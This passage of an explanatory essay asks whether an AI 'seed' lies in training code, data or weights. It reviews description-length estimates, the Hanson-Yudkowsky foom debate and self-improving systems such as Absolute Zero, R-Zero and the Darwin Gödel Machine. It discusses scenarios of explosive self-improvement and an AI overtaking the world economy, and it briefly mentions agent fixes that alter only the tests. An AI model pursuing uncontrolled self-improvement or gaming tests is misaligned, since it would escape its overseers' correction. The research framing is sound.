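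DeepSeek's code is surely longer than nanochat's, since it has to coordinate thousands of chips. But even if DeepSeek's code were a thousand times longer than nanochat's, V3's corpus would still be about 200,000 times larger than the code, and its weights 2,000 times. Yudkowsky planned for a great deal of code, but Karpathy's whole program is small enough that he pastes it into a language model's prompt and asks questions about it.

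### Prediction error as a description length

File size is a crude measure of what a corpus or a set of weights contains, because text is repetitive and the last digits of most weights hardly matter. Applying the previous section's inequality for K(weights) requires a figure for K(corpus), and training provides an upper bound on K(corpus).

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, explain the method with two people. Adapted to text, it goes like this. Alice has a corpus and wants to send it to Bob in as few bits as possible. Both have the training code and the same untrained network. Alice runs the network to get a probability for every possible first token. A standard technique called arithmetic coding then lets her send the real token in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that the network gave it. Bob decodes the token, both of them train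 their copies on it, and the copies remain identical. Alice uses the slightly improved network to encode the second token, and so on. The message costs

log₂(1/p₁) + log₂(1/p₂) + log₂(1/p₃) + …

The length of the compressed message is the training loss on each new piece of text, added up over the whole run. At the end, Bob has the corpus and the trained weights, although Alice never sent him the weights. The training code and the compressed message therefore make up a program that outputs both the corpus and the weights.

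Blier and Ollivier tried this on the labels of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, assuming that Bob already had the images. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 bits because there are ten possible digits, for a total of 199,000 bits. Sending a trained network first, at 32 bits per weight, would take more than 8.6 million bits before Alice sent any labels. Training the network as the labels were sent reduced the total to 4,100 bits. So a network can have far more weights than the data seem to justify and still describe the data compactly. Delétang and colleagues extended the idea to large language models in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), where a model trained mainly on text compressed images and speech better than the standard formats for each.

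For a language model, the sum can be estimated from a published formula for the loss. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one to more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the loss per token in natural-logarithm units, and dividing by 0.693 turns it into bits. For nanochat's 561 million parameters, the first two terms add up to 2.12 and stay there throughout the run. The last term falls as the network reads, and reaches 0.63 after 11.2 billion tokens. The final loss is therefore 2.75, or 3.97 bits per token. (That is 0.83 bits per character, which seems about right, since a somewhat larger nanochat reached 0.75 in January 2026.) The average of the last term over the whole run is 0.63/(1 − 0.28), or 0.88, so the average loss is 3.00, or 4.32 bits per token. Then:

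- The whole message costs 11.2 billion × 4.32 = 48.4 billion bits, or 6.05 GB.
- The same text at the final loss would cost 11.2 billion × 3.97 = 44.5 billion bits, or 5.56 GB.
- The difference is 3.9 billion bits, or 0.49 GB.

The 54 GB of text shrinks to about 6 GB. Most of that 6 GB is detail that even the finished network can't predict, such as which name comes next in a list. The remaining half a gigabyte is the estimated description length of the weights. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the loss curve and its final level, and Finzi and colleagues use the same quick estimate for epiplexity. It is less than half the size of the weights file but about 1,500 times the size of the code, so very little of what the network learned could have been in the program Karpathy wrote.

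The half-gigabyte estimate is probably too high. Hoffmann's formula describes the final losses of separate runs on different text, and a single run follows a somewhat different curve. Finzi and colleagues warn that the method subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result isn't guaranteed to be a bound on anything. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026) gives the subtraction some theoretical support. It proves that the difference is an upper bound on a description length for the weights, provided that length is measured relative to the weights the training procedure tends to produce. Even if the true figure were ten times smaller, it would be about 150 times the size of the code.

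By this formula, the description length grows as D^0.72, more slowly than the corpus. V3 had 1,300 times as many tokens as nanochat, so its description would be about 180 times longer, or roughly 90 GB. This estimate extrapolates the formula far beyond the runs it is based on.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Finzi and colleagues applied similar formulas to a trillion tokens each of language, images and video, with a compute budget of 10^25 FLOP. Language had the most learnable structure and images the least. In a smaller experiment on small images, over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values.

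### How much can one weight store?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage directly by training networks on random sequences, which had no grammar or other pattern to learn and could only be memorised. They drew every token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each 64-token sequence carried 704. After training, they computed how many bits were needed to encode the sequences with the network's help, and counted the reduction as the amount memorised.

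They repeated this with larger and larger sets of sequences. The network stored small sets completely, but eventually the total amount stored stopped rising, and they took the highest total as the network's capacity. Across models of roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.86 million parameters stored 25 million bits, which is about 36,000 of the random sequences. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These are lower bounds, because a better training procedure might have stored more.

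Other tests give different numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on synthetic facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter once the network had seen each fact 1,000 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which had networks memorise random labels, found only 0.78 bits per parameter. The number therefore depends heavily on what the network has to store and how the experimenters train it. Across these studies, though, capacity rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

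For nanochat, 3.6 bits per parameter comes to 2 billion bits. The estimate from the loss curve was 3.9 billion bits, or about 7 per parameter, which is hard to reconcile with Morris's result. The loss-curve estimate is more likely to be wrong, since that quick method tends to overestimate.

Two of Allen-Zhu and Li's findings are relevant to V3, which stores most of its weights in 8 bits and uses only a few of its sub-networks at a time. Reducing weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, although reducing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Using a mixture of 32 sub-networks reduced capacity by only a factor of 1.3, even though the model used less than 9% of its parameters for any one token. If both results carry over to a model as large as V3, it could hold about a trillion bits of facts, or 130 GB. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks together contain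 less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. However, 130 GB is only about 0.2% of the raw size of V3's corpus.

A trained network therefore can't be a copy of its corpus. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter amounts to about 0.002 bits per token. Morris and colleagues give the size of that corpus as around 7 TB, but that is half a byte per token, which is probably ten times too low for plain text. When they trained networks on real text, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, the networks memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting unseen text. One explanation is that a full network can make room only by storing what many passages share.

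Networks trained on the largest sets completed passages from their training data hardly more often than passages they had never read. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, and a network may well memorize a passage word for word if it appears thousands of times in a real corpus.

### What the line count leaves out

Nanochat's 8,304 lines rest on a great deal of other software. The file that lists its dependencies is 2,004 lines long. One of those dependencies, PyTorch, computes the slopes and runs the arithmetic on the chips, and contains well over a million lines. Below that are compilers, drivers and an operating system, and then the H100 chip with its 80 billion transistors. A fair count of the starting point would include all of this, or at least the parts that training uses, though a seed AI would also have needed an operating system and chips.

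The code also contains the results of many experiments, but you can't tell how many from its length. According to the nanochat documentation, training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, while a nanochat model of the same ability cost about $48 in March 2026. Karpathy credits advances across the whole stack, including chips and data as well as code. Many of the advances in code take only a few lines, but finding them meant training a lot of networks that turned out worse.

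Some of the human and machine effort behind a model goes into its data. The $100 nanochat is trained on a corpus called FineWeb-Edu. To make it, the company Hugging Face had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model grade web pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the grades, and kept the pages the classifier scored highly. So a model more than a hundred times the size of nanochat helped select its training data. In March 2026, switching to another filtered corpus, Nvidia's ClimbMix, cut the training time for a GPT-2-level model from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

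After the base model is trained, nanochat trains it further on 568,000 examples and then on another 21,400. Many are conversations written by larger models, and others are school mathematics problems written by people. DeepSeek used about 1.5 million examples at the corresponding stage for V3. An internal version of its reasoning model R1 produced the examples for mathematics and programming. An older DeepSeek model drafted many of the other answers, which human annotators then checked. All this work adds at most a few gigabytes of text to the figures in the table.

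### A child's exposure to words

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well a model can learn language from about as many words as a child hears. Entrants in its main track may use at most 100 million words, roughly the number the organisers estimate a child has heard by age 13. A smaller track allows 10 million.

If a word and the space after it take six characters, nanochat's corpus contains about 9 billion words, or 90 times what that child has heard. V3's contains about 12 trillion, or 120,000 times as much. A child who has heard 100 million words can hold a conversation and follow an argument, while nanochat, with 90 times as many, makes a lot of mistakes in both.

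Models entered in BabyLM have learned a good deal of grammar from 100 million words. In the 2024 round, the best entry combined two kinds of training on the same text, predicting the next word and filling in blanks. But the organisers also found a strong relationship between an entry's training compute and its score. The rules limited the number of words in the training text but not how many times a model could train on them, so an entrant with more chips could get more out of the same text. From 2025 the organisers allowed at most ten passes over the text.

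Children also see what people are talking about, and other people answer them, which might explain part of the gap. The 2024 round had a track for models that learned from images as well as text, but none of the entries beat the organisers' baseline models.

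## Is the seed the code, and could a short program still be enough?

A child learns to talk and reason from far fewer words than any large language model gets, so there must be a much more efficient way to learn than today's training code. The human genome, which contains the instructions for growing a child's brain, is also a fairly small file. These facts are the best argument that the right program could still be a seed by itself, and that laboratories need enormous corpora only because nobody has found it yet.

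### The length of the recipe for a brain

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome is 6 billion bits, or 750 MB. (Each person has two copies, but they are nearly identical.) That is roughly what fits on a CD, and less than the 1.1 GB of weights in the $100 nanochat. The part that describes the brain must be smaller, because the genome also describes the rest of the body, and much of it is repetitive or has no known use. Only about 1.5% of the genome, or 11 MB, encodes proteins, although other stretches control when and where cells make them.

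A finished brain holds far more than that. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique of the idea that AI will improve explosively, puts the brain's capacity at about 10 TB, or 13,000 times the size of the genome. The genome therefore can't be a list of connection strengths. It has to be a set of rules for growing a brain that then adjusts its own connections, which makes it more like training code than like weights. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity:

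K(newborn learner) ≤ 6 billion bits + c

Here c covers whatever it takes to read the genome and turn it into a brain.

The 750 MB figure is a limit on length, and a short program can be extremely hard to find, just as a forty-character password can be extremely hard to guess. Evolution has been testing nervous systems in living animals for about half a billion years, and the size of the genome doesn't reflect that effort. Researchers needn't repeat the whole search, since they can study brains and use calculus to guide their own search. But you can't tell from the genome's size how much searching is left.

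The constant c also hides some work. A genome does nothing outside a cell. The egg supplies the machinery that reads it, and the proteins fold according to the laws of chemistry, much as a training script depends on an operating system and chips. This may add few bits, because the genome itself describes most of the cell's machinery. But a programmer who wanted to run the genome directly would have to simulate the chemistry of a growing embryo, which nobody can do.

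Children also take in much more than words. By a common estimate, each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over thirteen years of waking hours, that comes to about 340 TB from one eye, nearly five times the estimated size of DeepSeek-V3's corpus. Raw bits are a poor measure here, since most of what an eye sends is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk and reason. Still, comparing only word counts makes children seem to learn from less data than they do.

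Children also grow up in a culture. People with more or less modern brains have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, but they took up farming only about 12,000 years ago and modern science only in the last few centuries. A person clearly can't become a physicist in one lifetime without learning what many earlier people worked out. But humanity produced the first of that knowledge without being taught it. Deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no shared language until new schools brought them together, created a sign language with its own grammar. So the genome is enough to get to science if it can run in millions of bodies for hundreds of thousands of years, but a single learner that has to get there quickly also needs a corpus of some kind.

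### Architecture against content

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over this question at length, first in blog posts in late 2008 and then in a live debate in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts and a transcript. ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself explosively.)

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another so fast that the company takes over the world economy. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team used its own tools to make better ones, but within a few years it had lost most of its funding. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come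 from a large community of builders and users.

By 2011 the two were describing their disagreement in terms of architecture, the general structure of a thinking system, and content, all the particular facts, routines and strategies in it. Yudkowsky thought that architecture mattered most and that the field still needed about ten insights, each roughly as big as Judea Pearl's mathematical account of cause and effect. He based this partly on how much cognitive science already seemed to understand and partly on a comparison with chimpanzees. Human and chimp brains have almost the same areas, and he thought five million years of separate evolution was too short to add much complicated machinery. Yet chimps do no science, so he concluded that a small difference in architecture had let humans overtake animals that had been building up their skills for millions of years.

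Hanson agreed that something had happened to humans, but he thought it was the ability to pass on culture, and that culture then produced most of humanity's later gains. If you gave some people better brains and left them alone in a forest, he said, everyone else would still outcompete them. He compared a mind to New York, which is a good city because of thousands of separate features. A better-planned city in the desert would attract few people. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

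Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how quickly a good architecture could acquire content by itself. Yudkowsky's scenario required a program that started out knowing almost nothing and, a few weeks later, knew more than the rest of the world combined. Hanson agreed that such a machine would be dangerous, but he didn't believe that one or two ideas, or even ten, could be that powerful. He pointed out that most successes in AI had come when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods with more computation.

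The argument resumed six years later, after DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program as evidence for his side. It had become superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It used one network where earlier versions had used two, and it played better than they did without using anything people had learned about Go over the centuries. Yudkowsky also took Hanson's view to imply that a single laboratory shouldn't get far ahead, because each new application of AI would need many components from many companies, but AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that.

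Hanson thought this was very weak evidence, since he had always expected narrow tools to make fast progress without much content. He said you should look at broad systems to find out how complex they have to be, and AlphaGo Zero wasn't one.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* points out that programs like AlphaZero beat people only after far more practice than any person could fit into a lifetime. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, so playing as many as AlphaZero would take about 240 such lifetimes. Go is also simple enough that a very small program can reproduce its rules exactly. DeepMind's later system for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see the whole map, started from records of human games.

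Large language models are broad enough to be the sort of evidence Hanson wanted, and each man can claim part of it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score their predictions, goes through the debate topic by topic:

| Question | Who came closer, according to the scoring |
|---|---|
| Is it promising to write down common knowledge by hand? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes |
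| Will different AI systems be able to share what they learn? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Will an improvement to one system help others? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |
| Does human content matter less than the right architecture? | Too unclear to call |

The first row refers to Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter millions of facts into a database as logical statements. Lenat also wrote Eurisko. Hanson admired Cyc, and Yudkowsky thought it had almost no chance. Yudkowsky did worst on the fifth row, where he had guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps on one from 1996.

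Readers disputed several of these verdicts. One pointed out that companies mostly train each new language model from scratch, which would be surprising if AI systems could easily share what they know. Another said he would rather have sent researchers in 2008 a paper than a shipment of modern chips. The paper he chose was the one from 2017 that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. He thought the researchers would soon have built the hardware once they knew what to run on it. The scorer replied that the deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image classifier that used old algorithms and differed from earlier work mainly by running a big network on graphics chips.

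Language models turned out to have simpler and more general architectures than even Yudkowsky had expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of the argument about AlphaGo Zero also fits GPT-2 and GPT-3. A plain transformer with a lot of computing power had beaten all kinds of specialised programs. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 was further toward his side of the argument than his own position had been, but the scorer searched the 700-page book and couldn't find him clearly predicting it.

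Hanson looks right about how much content an AI would need and wrong about how an AI would acquire it. The training code extracted it from human writing, without anyone entering it as logical statements. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky's AI in a basement also absorbs what it needs by reading the Internet. But that AI already works before it starts reading, whereas a transformer has to be trained on the text first.

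### A simple core that nobody has found

Hanson's view could still turn out to be true of language models but not of intelligence in general. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, made that case in 2025. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that language models don't have it, and that companies are making up for this with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

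Byrnes starts from the fact that a group of humans can think of a business, found it and build it to a billion dollars a year without help from any other kind of mind. The same brain design that evolved on the savannah also let people develop farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes attributes most of this to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers. Dozens of theories about what the layers do contradict one another. If one of them were correct and complete, Byrnes argues, somebody could turn it into a program that does what the cortex does. Nobody has, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

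He thinks language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, which lets them progress quickly but stops helping somewhere around what people already know. A brain-like program would have to work everything out from a blank start, as AlphaZero did, and would look unimpressive for a long time. Once it could reach human understanding, it would need little more work to go further. He guesses that between zero and thirty person-years of research would take it from the first impressive results to far beyond human ability.

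Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a good home computer, could run a human-level AI at human speed and also train it from scratch. Elsewhere he puts the training at a thousandth of what the largest language models needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations (FLOP), so a thousandth would be 2 × 10^22. Ten data-centre chips running at 10^15 operations a second each could do that in about 23 days, but a gaming card sustaining 10^14 a second would need more than six years. Byrnes seems to have in mind a single card finishing in less than a year, which would require a total several times lower than 2 × 10^22.

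Other estimates are much higher. One person who replied to Byrnes suggested about 3 × 10^23 operations for a human lifetime of learning. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* starts with 10^14 signals a second across the brain's connections over a billion seconds, about 32 years, for a total of 10^23. It then raises this to between 10^24 and 10^26 because this kind of work suits GPUs badly. Even the low end is fifty times Byrnes's figure. Memory is a problem too. According to another reply, the brain has about 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would fill 100 TB, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. Byrnes doesn't accept that a program would have to match the brain connection for connection. His guess depends on his own theory of what the brain is computing, and there's no good way to check it until someone builds a working version.

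Some replies attack the existence proof. One reader complained that brains are messy, so it's odd to use them as evidence for something simpler than a language model. Byrnes could answer that the mess and everything else have to fit in 750 MB. Another reader thought that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same thing, building a big predictive model of the world, and that language models lack something closer to the older parts of the brain beneath the cortex. If so, the missing piece might add to a language model rather than replace it.

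Others doubted that there is much left to find. Researchers' alternatives to the transformer tend to match it without clearly beating it, which one reader took as a sign that most of the gains come from scale. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues at greater length that a sudden, many-fold improvement in design seems unlikely, because evolution repeatedly arrived at similar neural circuits in distantly related animals and human researchers have since arrived at neural networks too. But another reader pointed out that if the alternatives all match the transformer, they may share its limits. The argument from evolution shows at most that neural networks are a good idea. It doesn't show that the best-known way to train one is anywhere near as good as the brain's, and the gap between a child and nanochat is some reason to think it isn't.

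Byrnes also has to explain why nobody has found such a valuable algorithm already. He concedes that this kind of oversight is rare, and gives wheels on suitcases as an example of something simple that people missed for a long time. The example shows that such an oversight can happen, but not that it is likely in a field where thousands of well-paid people are looking.

His claim that language models will never get there has held up less well. In the 2025 discussion, someone who works with mathematics wrote that OpenAI's o3 model made a mistake more than 95% of the time when asked for a nontrivial proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If even a modest share of the manuscripts are new and correct, existing human knowledge doesn't limit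 such models much, at least in a subject where a program can check the answers.

Byrnes's own test was whether AI could run a large project with no human stepping in, and the record on that is less clear. The news site Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. No model is known to have built a billion-dollar company by itself. If one did, Byrnes would be wrong about language models, but a much shorter route could still exist that nobody had needed to look for.

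### Experiments with very little data

A few researchers have tested how well better code can make up for missing data. The most extreme attempt is CompressARC, which trains on a single puzzle.

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied, such as "shift every object one cell to the right". The solver must then produce the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, treated this as a compression problem. The idea is to find the shortest program that prints all the grids in the puzzle, with anything allowed in place of the missing one. A program that uses the hidden rule will probably be shorter than one that stores every grid cell by cell, so whatever the shortest program prints for the missing grid is a good guess at the answer.

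Nobody can search through all short programs, so CompressARC uses a small neural network of 76,000 weights. The network starts from random weights for every puzzle. It takes in a block of random numbers, z, and outputs a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid. The training code then adjusts the weights and the distribution of z to reduce

L = (information stored in z) + (information needed to correct the known grids)

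Both terms are approximate lengths in bits. If z is pure noise, it takes no bits, and the more it specifies, the more bits it takes. The missing grid appears in neither term, so the network fills it in as a by-product of describing the other grids in few bits.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the solver has to colour each side box according to its direction from the centre. After 50 steps CompressARC had copied the lines into its answer, and by 350 it was putting the right colours in the right boxes. Liao and Gu found that, at the end, z contained the positions of the lines and a small table matching four colours to four directions, and that nearly everything else in it had gone back to noise.

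CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, which it had never trained on as a set. It took about 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070, a consumer gaming card, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report. A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75%. Both networks had the same data, so the more than twenty-five-fold difference came from the code.

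But Liao and Gu built much of CompressARC's knowledge of puzzles into that code, so it didn't have to come from a corpus. They designed the network so that swapping colours, rotating a grid or flipping it makes no difference by default. They also gave it special operations, such as shifting a pattern by one cell, and used the training puzzles to help them decide what to build in. The network's limits follow from the same choices. For example, it extends patterns well over short distances but badly over long ones. Even without a neural network, an older program that searches through combinations of hand-written rules scored 40% on a different set of ARC puzzles.

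The Tiny Recursive Model relaxes the conditions a little. In *Less is More*, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a two-layer network with 7 million weights and applied it repeatedly so that it could revise its own answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, ahead of several language models with thousands of times as many weights. It learned from all the public puzzles, plus recoloured and rotated copies of them. It also solved 87% of a set of very hard sudokus after training on 1,000 examples.

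All of these are puzzles on small grids with one exact answer, and neither network can read a sentence. Large language models have also overtaken both networks on ARC-AGI-1, where the best were scoring about 98% by 2026. The small networks show that a specialised learner can get by with very little data, but Byrnes needs a general one.

For language, the savings so far are smaller. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. That's about 160 million words by the word lengths used for nanochat, somewhat more than a child hears by age 13. Using a bigger network and going through the text more times helps only up to a point, after which the network memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything new. The researchers prevented this by making a standard penalty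 on large weights about thirty times its usual strength. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions.

They then extended the trend to estimate the loss from averaging an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size. The ordinary method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss. A single network trained to imitate a group of networks kept 83% of the benefit of averaging at an eighth of the group's size.

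A fivefold reduction in data is a lot for changes that take so little code. Even with that reduction, DeepSeek-V3 would still need about 23,000 times as many words as a child hears by 13. The method also uses a great deal of computing power, so a laboratory that used it would be trading data for computation.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

Karpathy has proposed a different kind of small seed. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that training a network on a corpus both fills it with facts and develops general methods for solving problems. He suspects that the facts partly get in the way, because a model can rely on memory when it should reason. He would like to strip out most of the facts and keep what he calls the cognitive core, which could reason, look things up, and recognize gaps in its knowledge. He guessed that a billion weights might be enough, reasoning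 in part that today's models are so large because so much of their training text is rubbish.

At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per weight, a billion weights could hold about 250 MB, which is a third the size of the genome and small enough to copy onto a phone. But nobody knows how to write such a core by hand, and Karpathy didn't suggest trying. He expected large models to pick out the useful parts of the training text, and thought the core would probably learn from a better model too, so producing the small core would still take a very large process. It's also uncertain how cleanly reasoning can be separated from knowledge. A doctor who had to look up every fact about the body would probably be worse as well as slower, because it takes some knowledge to notice what needs looking up.

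The code on its own isn't a seed, at least for now. In a modern system, it is the improver during training because it contains the rule that changes the weights. It's also a small but necessary part of the starting point. Anyone can download nanochat, but they can't train a model with it without a corpus and chips. The code isn't the thing improved, since training doesn't change it.

If Byrnes is right, the starting point would be almost entirely code, and a few people with ten rented chips could do the rest. But the program would improve what it had learned, not necessarily its own learning rule. Byrnes says his scenario doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, although he thinks self-improvement could speed things up towards the end. His machine is closer to Turing's child than to the program Yudkowsky set out to write in 2000.

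## Is the seed the weights?

Once a laboratory has a base model, it needs very little extra data to get new abilities out of it. DeepSeek-V3 was first trained on trillions of tokens, but the next stage of its training used only about 1.5 million examples. The weights are also far smaller than the corpus, and anyone who copies the file gets the result of the whole training run. So the weights look a lot like a seed, a compact object that already has general ability and could grow from there.

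It is less clear whether the weights can make themselves grow. Since 2025, researchers have let trained models generate their own practice problems, rewrite their own scaffolds and write text for their own further training.

### Practice problems that a model invents

Reinforcement learning trains a model on graded practice tasks and makes high-scoring attempts more likely. People usually write the tasks, but in *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both invent programming problems and solve them.

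1. The model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one, consisting of a short Python program and an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. If it crashes, gives two different outputs or uses certain risky packages, the problem is thrown out. Otherwise the output goes into the answer key.
3. The model gets part of the problem and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.
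4. Python checks the answers, and the training code rewards the model for correct solutions and for good problems.

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for inventing a problem is

r = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

With eight attempts, the reward for a problem is 0.875 if the model solves it once and 0.125 if it solves it seven times. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for problems the model can barely solve. The researchers supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

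Absolute Zero tested this on the coding version of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7 billion weights. The model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the gain was in mathematics, even though all the practice was in programming. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-collected problems, scored 48.6. But that model started from the general version of Qwen2.5, and Absolute Zero reached 46.8 when it started from the same version. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version scored 46.7. So self-made practice came close to replacing the human-collected problems, but it didn't clearly beat them.

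"Zero data" refers only to the practice problems. Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. The researchers also chose the kinds of problem, wrote the prompts and the reward formula, and supplied Python. AlphaZero could start from random weights because even random legal moves produce a game with a result. A language model with random weights would write gibberish that Python could not run, so the training code would have nothing to reward.

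The results also depended heavily on the model they started from:

| Starting model | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The two larger Qwen models started with about the same score, but the 14-billion-parameter one gained more, so it presumably had abilities that its first score didn't show. In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained the general 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems but not to invent better ones. This lowered the final average by only 1.4 points, so learning what to practise, which is the part most like a seed AI, contributed fairly little.

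R-Zero, another system from 2025, does without Python. As *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes it, a Challenger model writes questions and a Solver model answers them. They take turns training, and each stays frozen while the other learns. There is no answer key, so the Solver answers each question many times and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

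r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

The Challenger's reward is highest when exactly half the answers agree. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) adds that R-Zero penalises the Challenger for repeating itself. Voting works for questions that no program can check, but the majority may be wrong. If six answers out of ten share a mistake, the training pushes the other four towards it.

The reward has another weakness. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), a paper on teaching models to use tools, objects that the reward measures how confused the Solver is rather than whether the Solver would learn from the question. A question about a hidden coin flip could earn the maximum reward because the Solver's answers would split about evenly, but the Solver would learn nothing from it.

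Loops like this often break down. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that training may collapse after early gains, partly because differently worded questions can exercise the same skill. R-Zero also compares questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to old ones in later batches. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), describes a study in which training collapsed by default whenever the filtering of training data failed or the reward was no longer grounded in reality.

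Some newer systems bring in information from outside. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models that use a search engine, and reports that they match or beat models trained on human-written questions. Another system, SPICE, takes its questions from a collection of documents. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that SPICE therefore still depends on human-written text, and describes fully self-driven improvement as an open problem.

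### A model that rewrites its scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Yudkowsky's original plan because it edits its own readable source code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change first and then tests it.

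The first agent was a simple one, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside a Python scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. In each of 80 steps, a search program picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants. OpenAI's o1 model read the records of a task that this agent had failed and proposed an improvement, which the agent then added by editing its own scaffold. Each new agent attempted 10 programming tasks, and promising ones went on to 60 and sometimes 200. Only about half the new agents could still edit code, and the search program discarded the others.

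A competent engineer might have suggested these changes. Agents learned to view part of a file and replace a single passage. They started again if their fix was empty or altered only the tests. They also wrote several fixes and had a model pick the best.

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. OpenHands, a human-built scaffold for the same Claude model, solved 51% of the same 200 tasks.

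Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% |

When the original agent makes every edit, there is no recursive self-improvement, because the editor never gets better. That version still gained 19 of the 30 points before levelling off. Recursion therefore seems to have added about 11 points, though a single run of such a noisy process isn't enough for a precise estimate. Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit spoiled everything after it.

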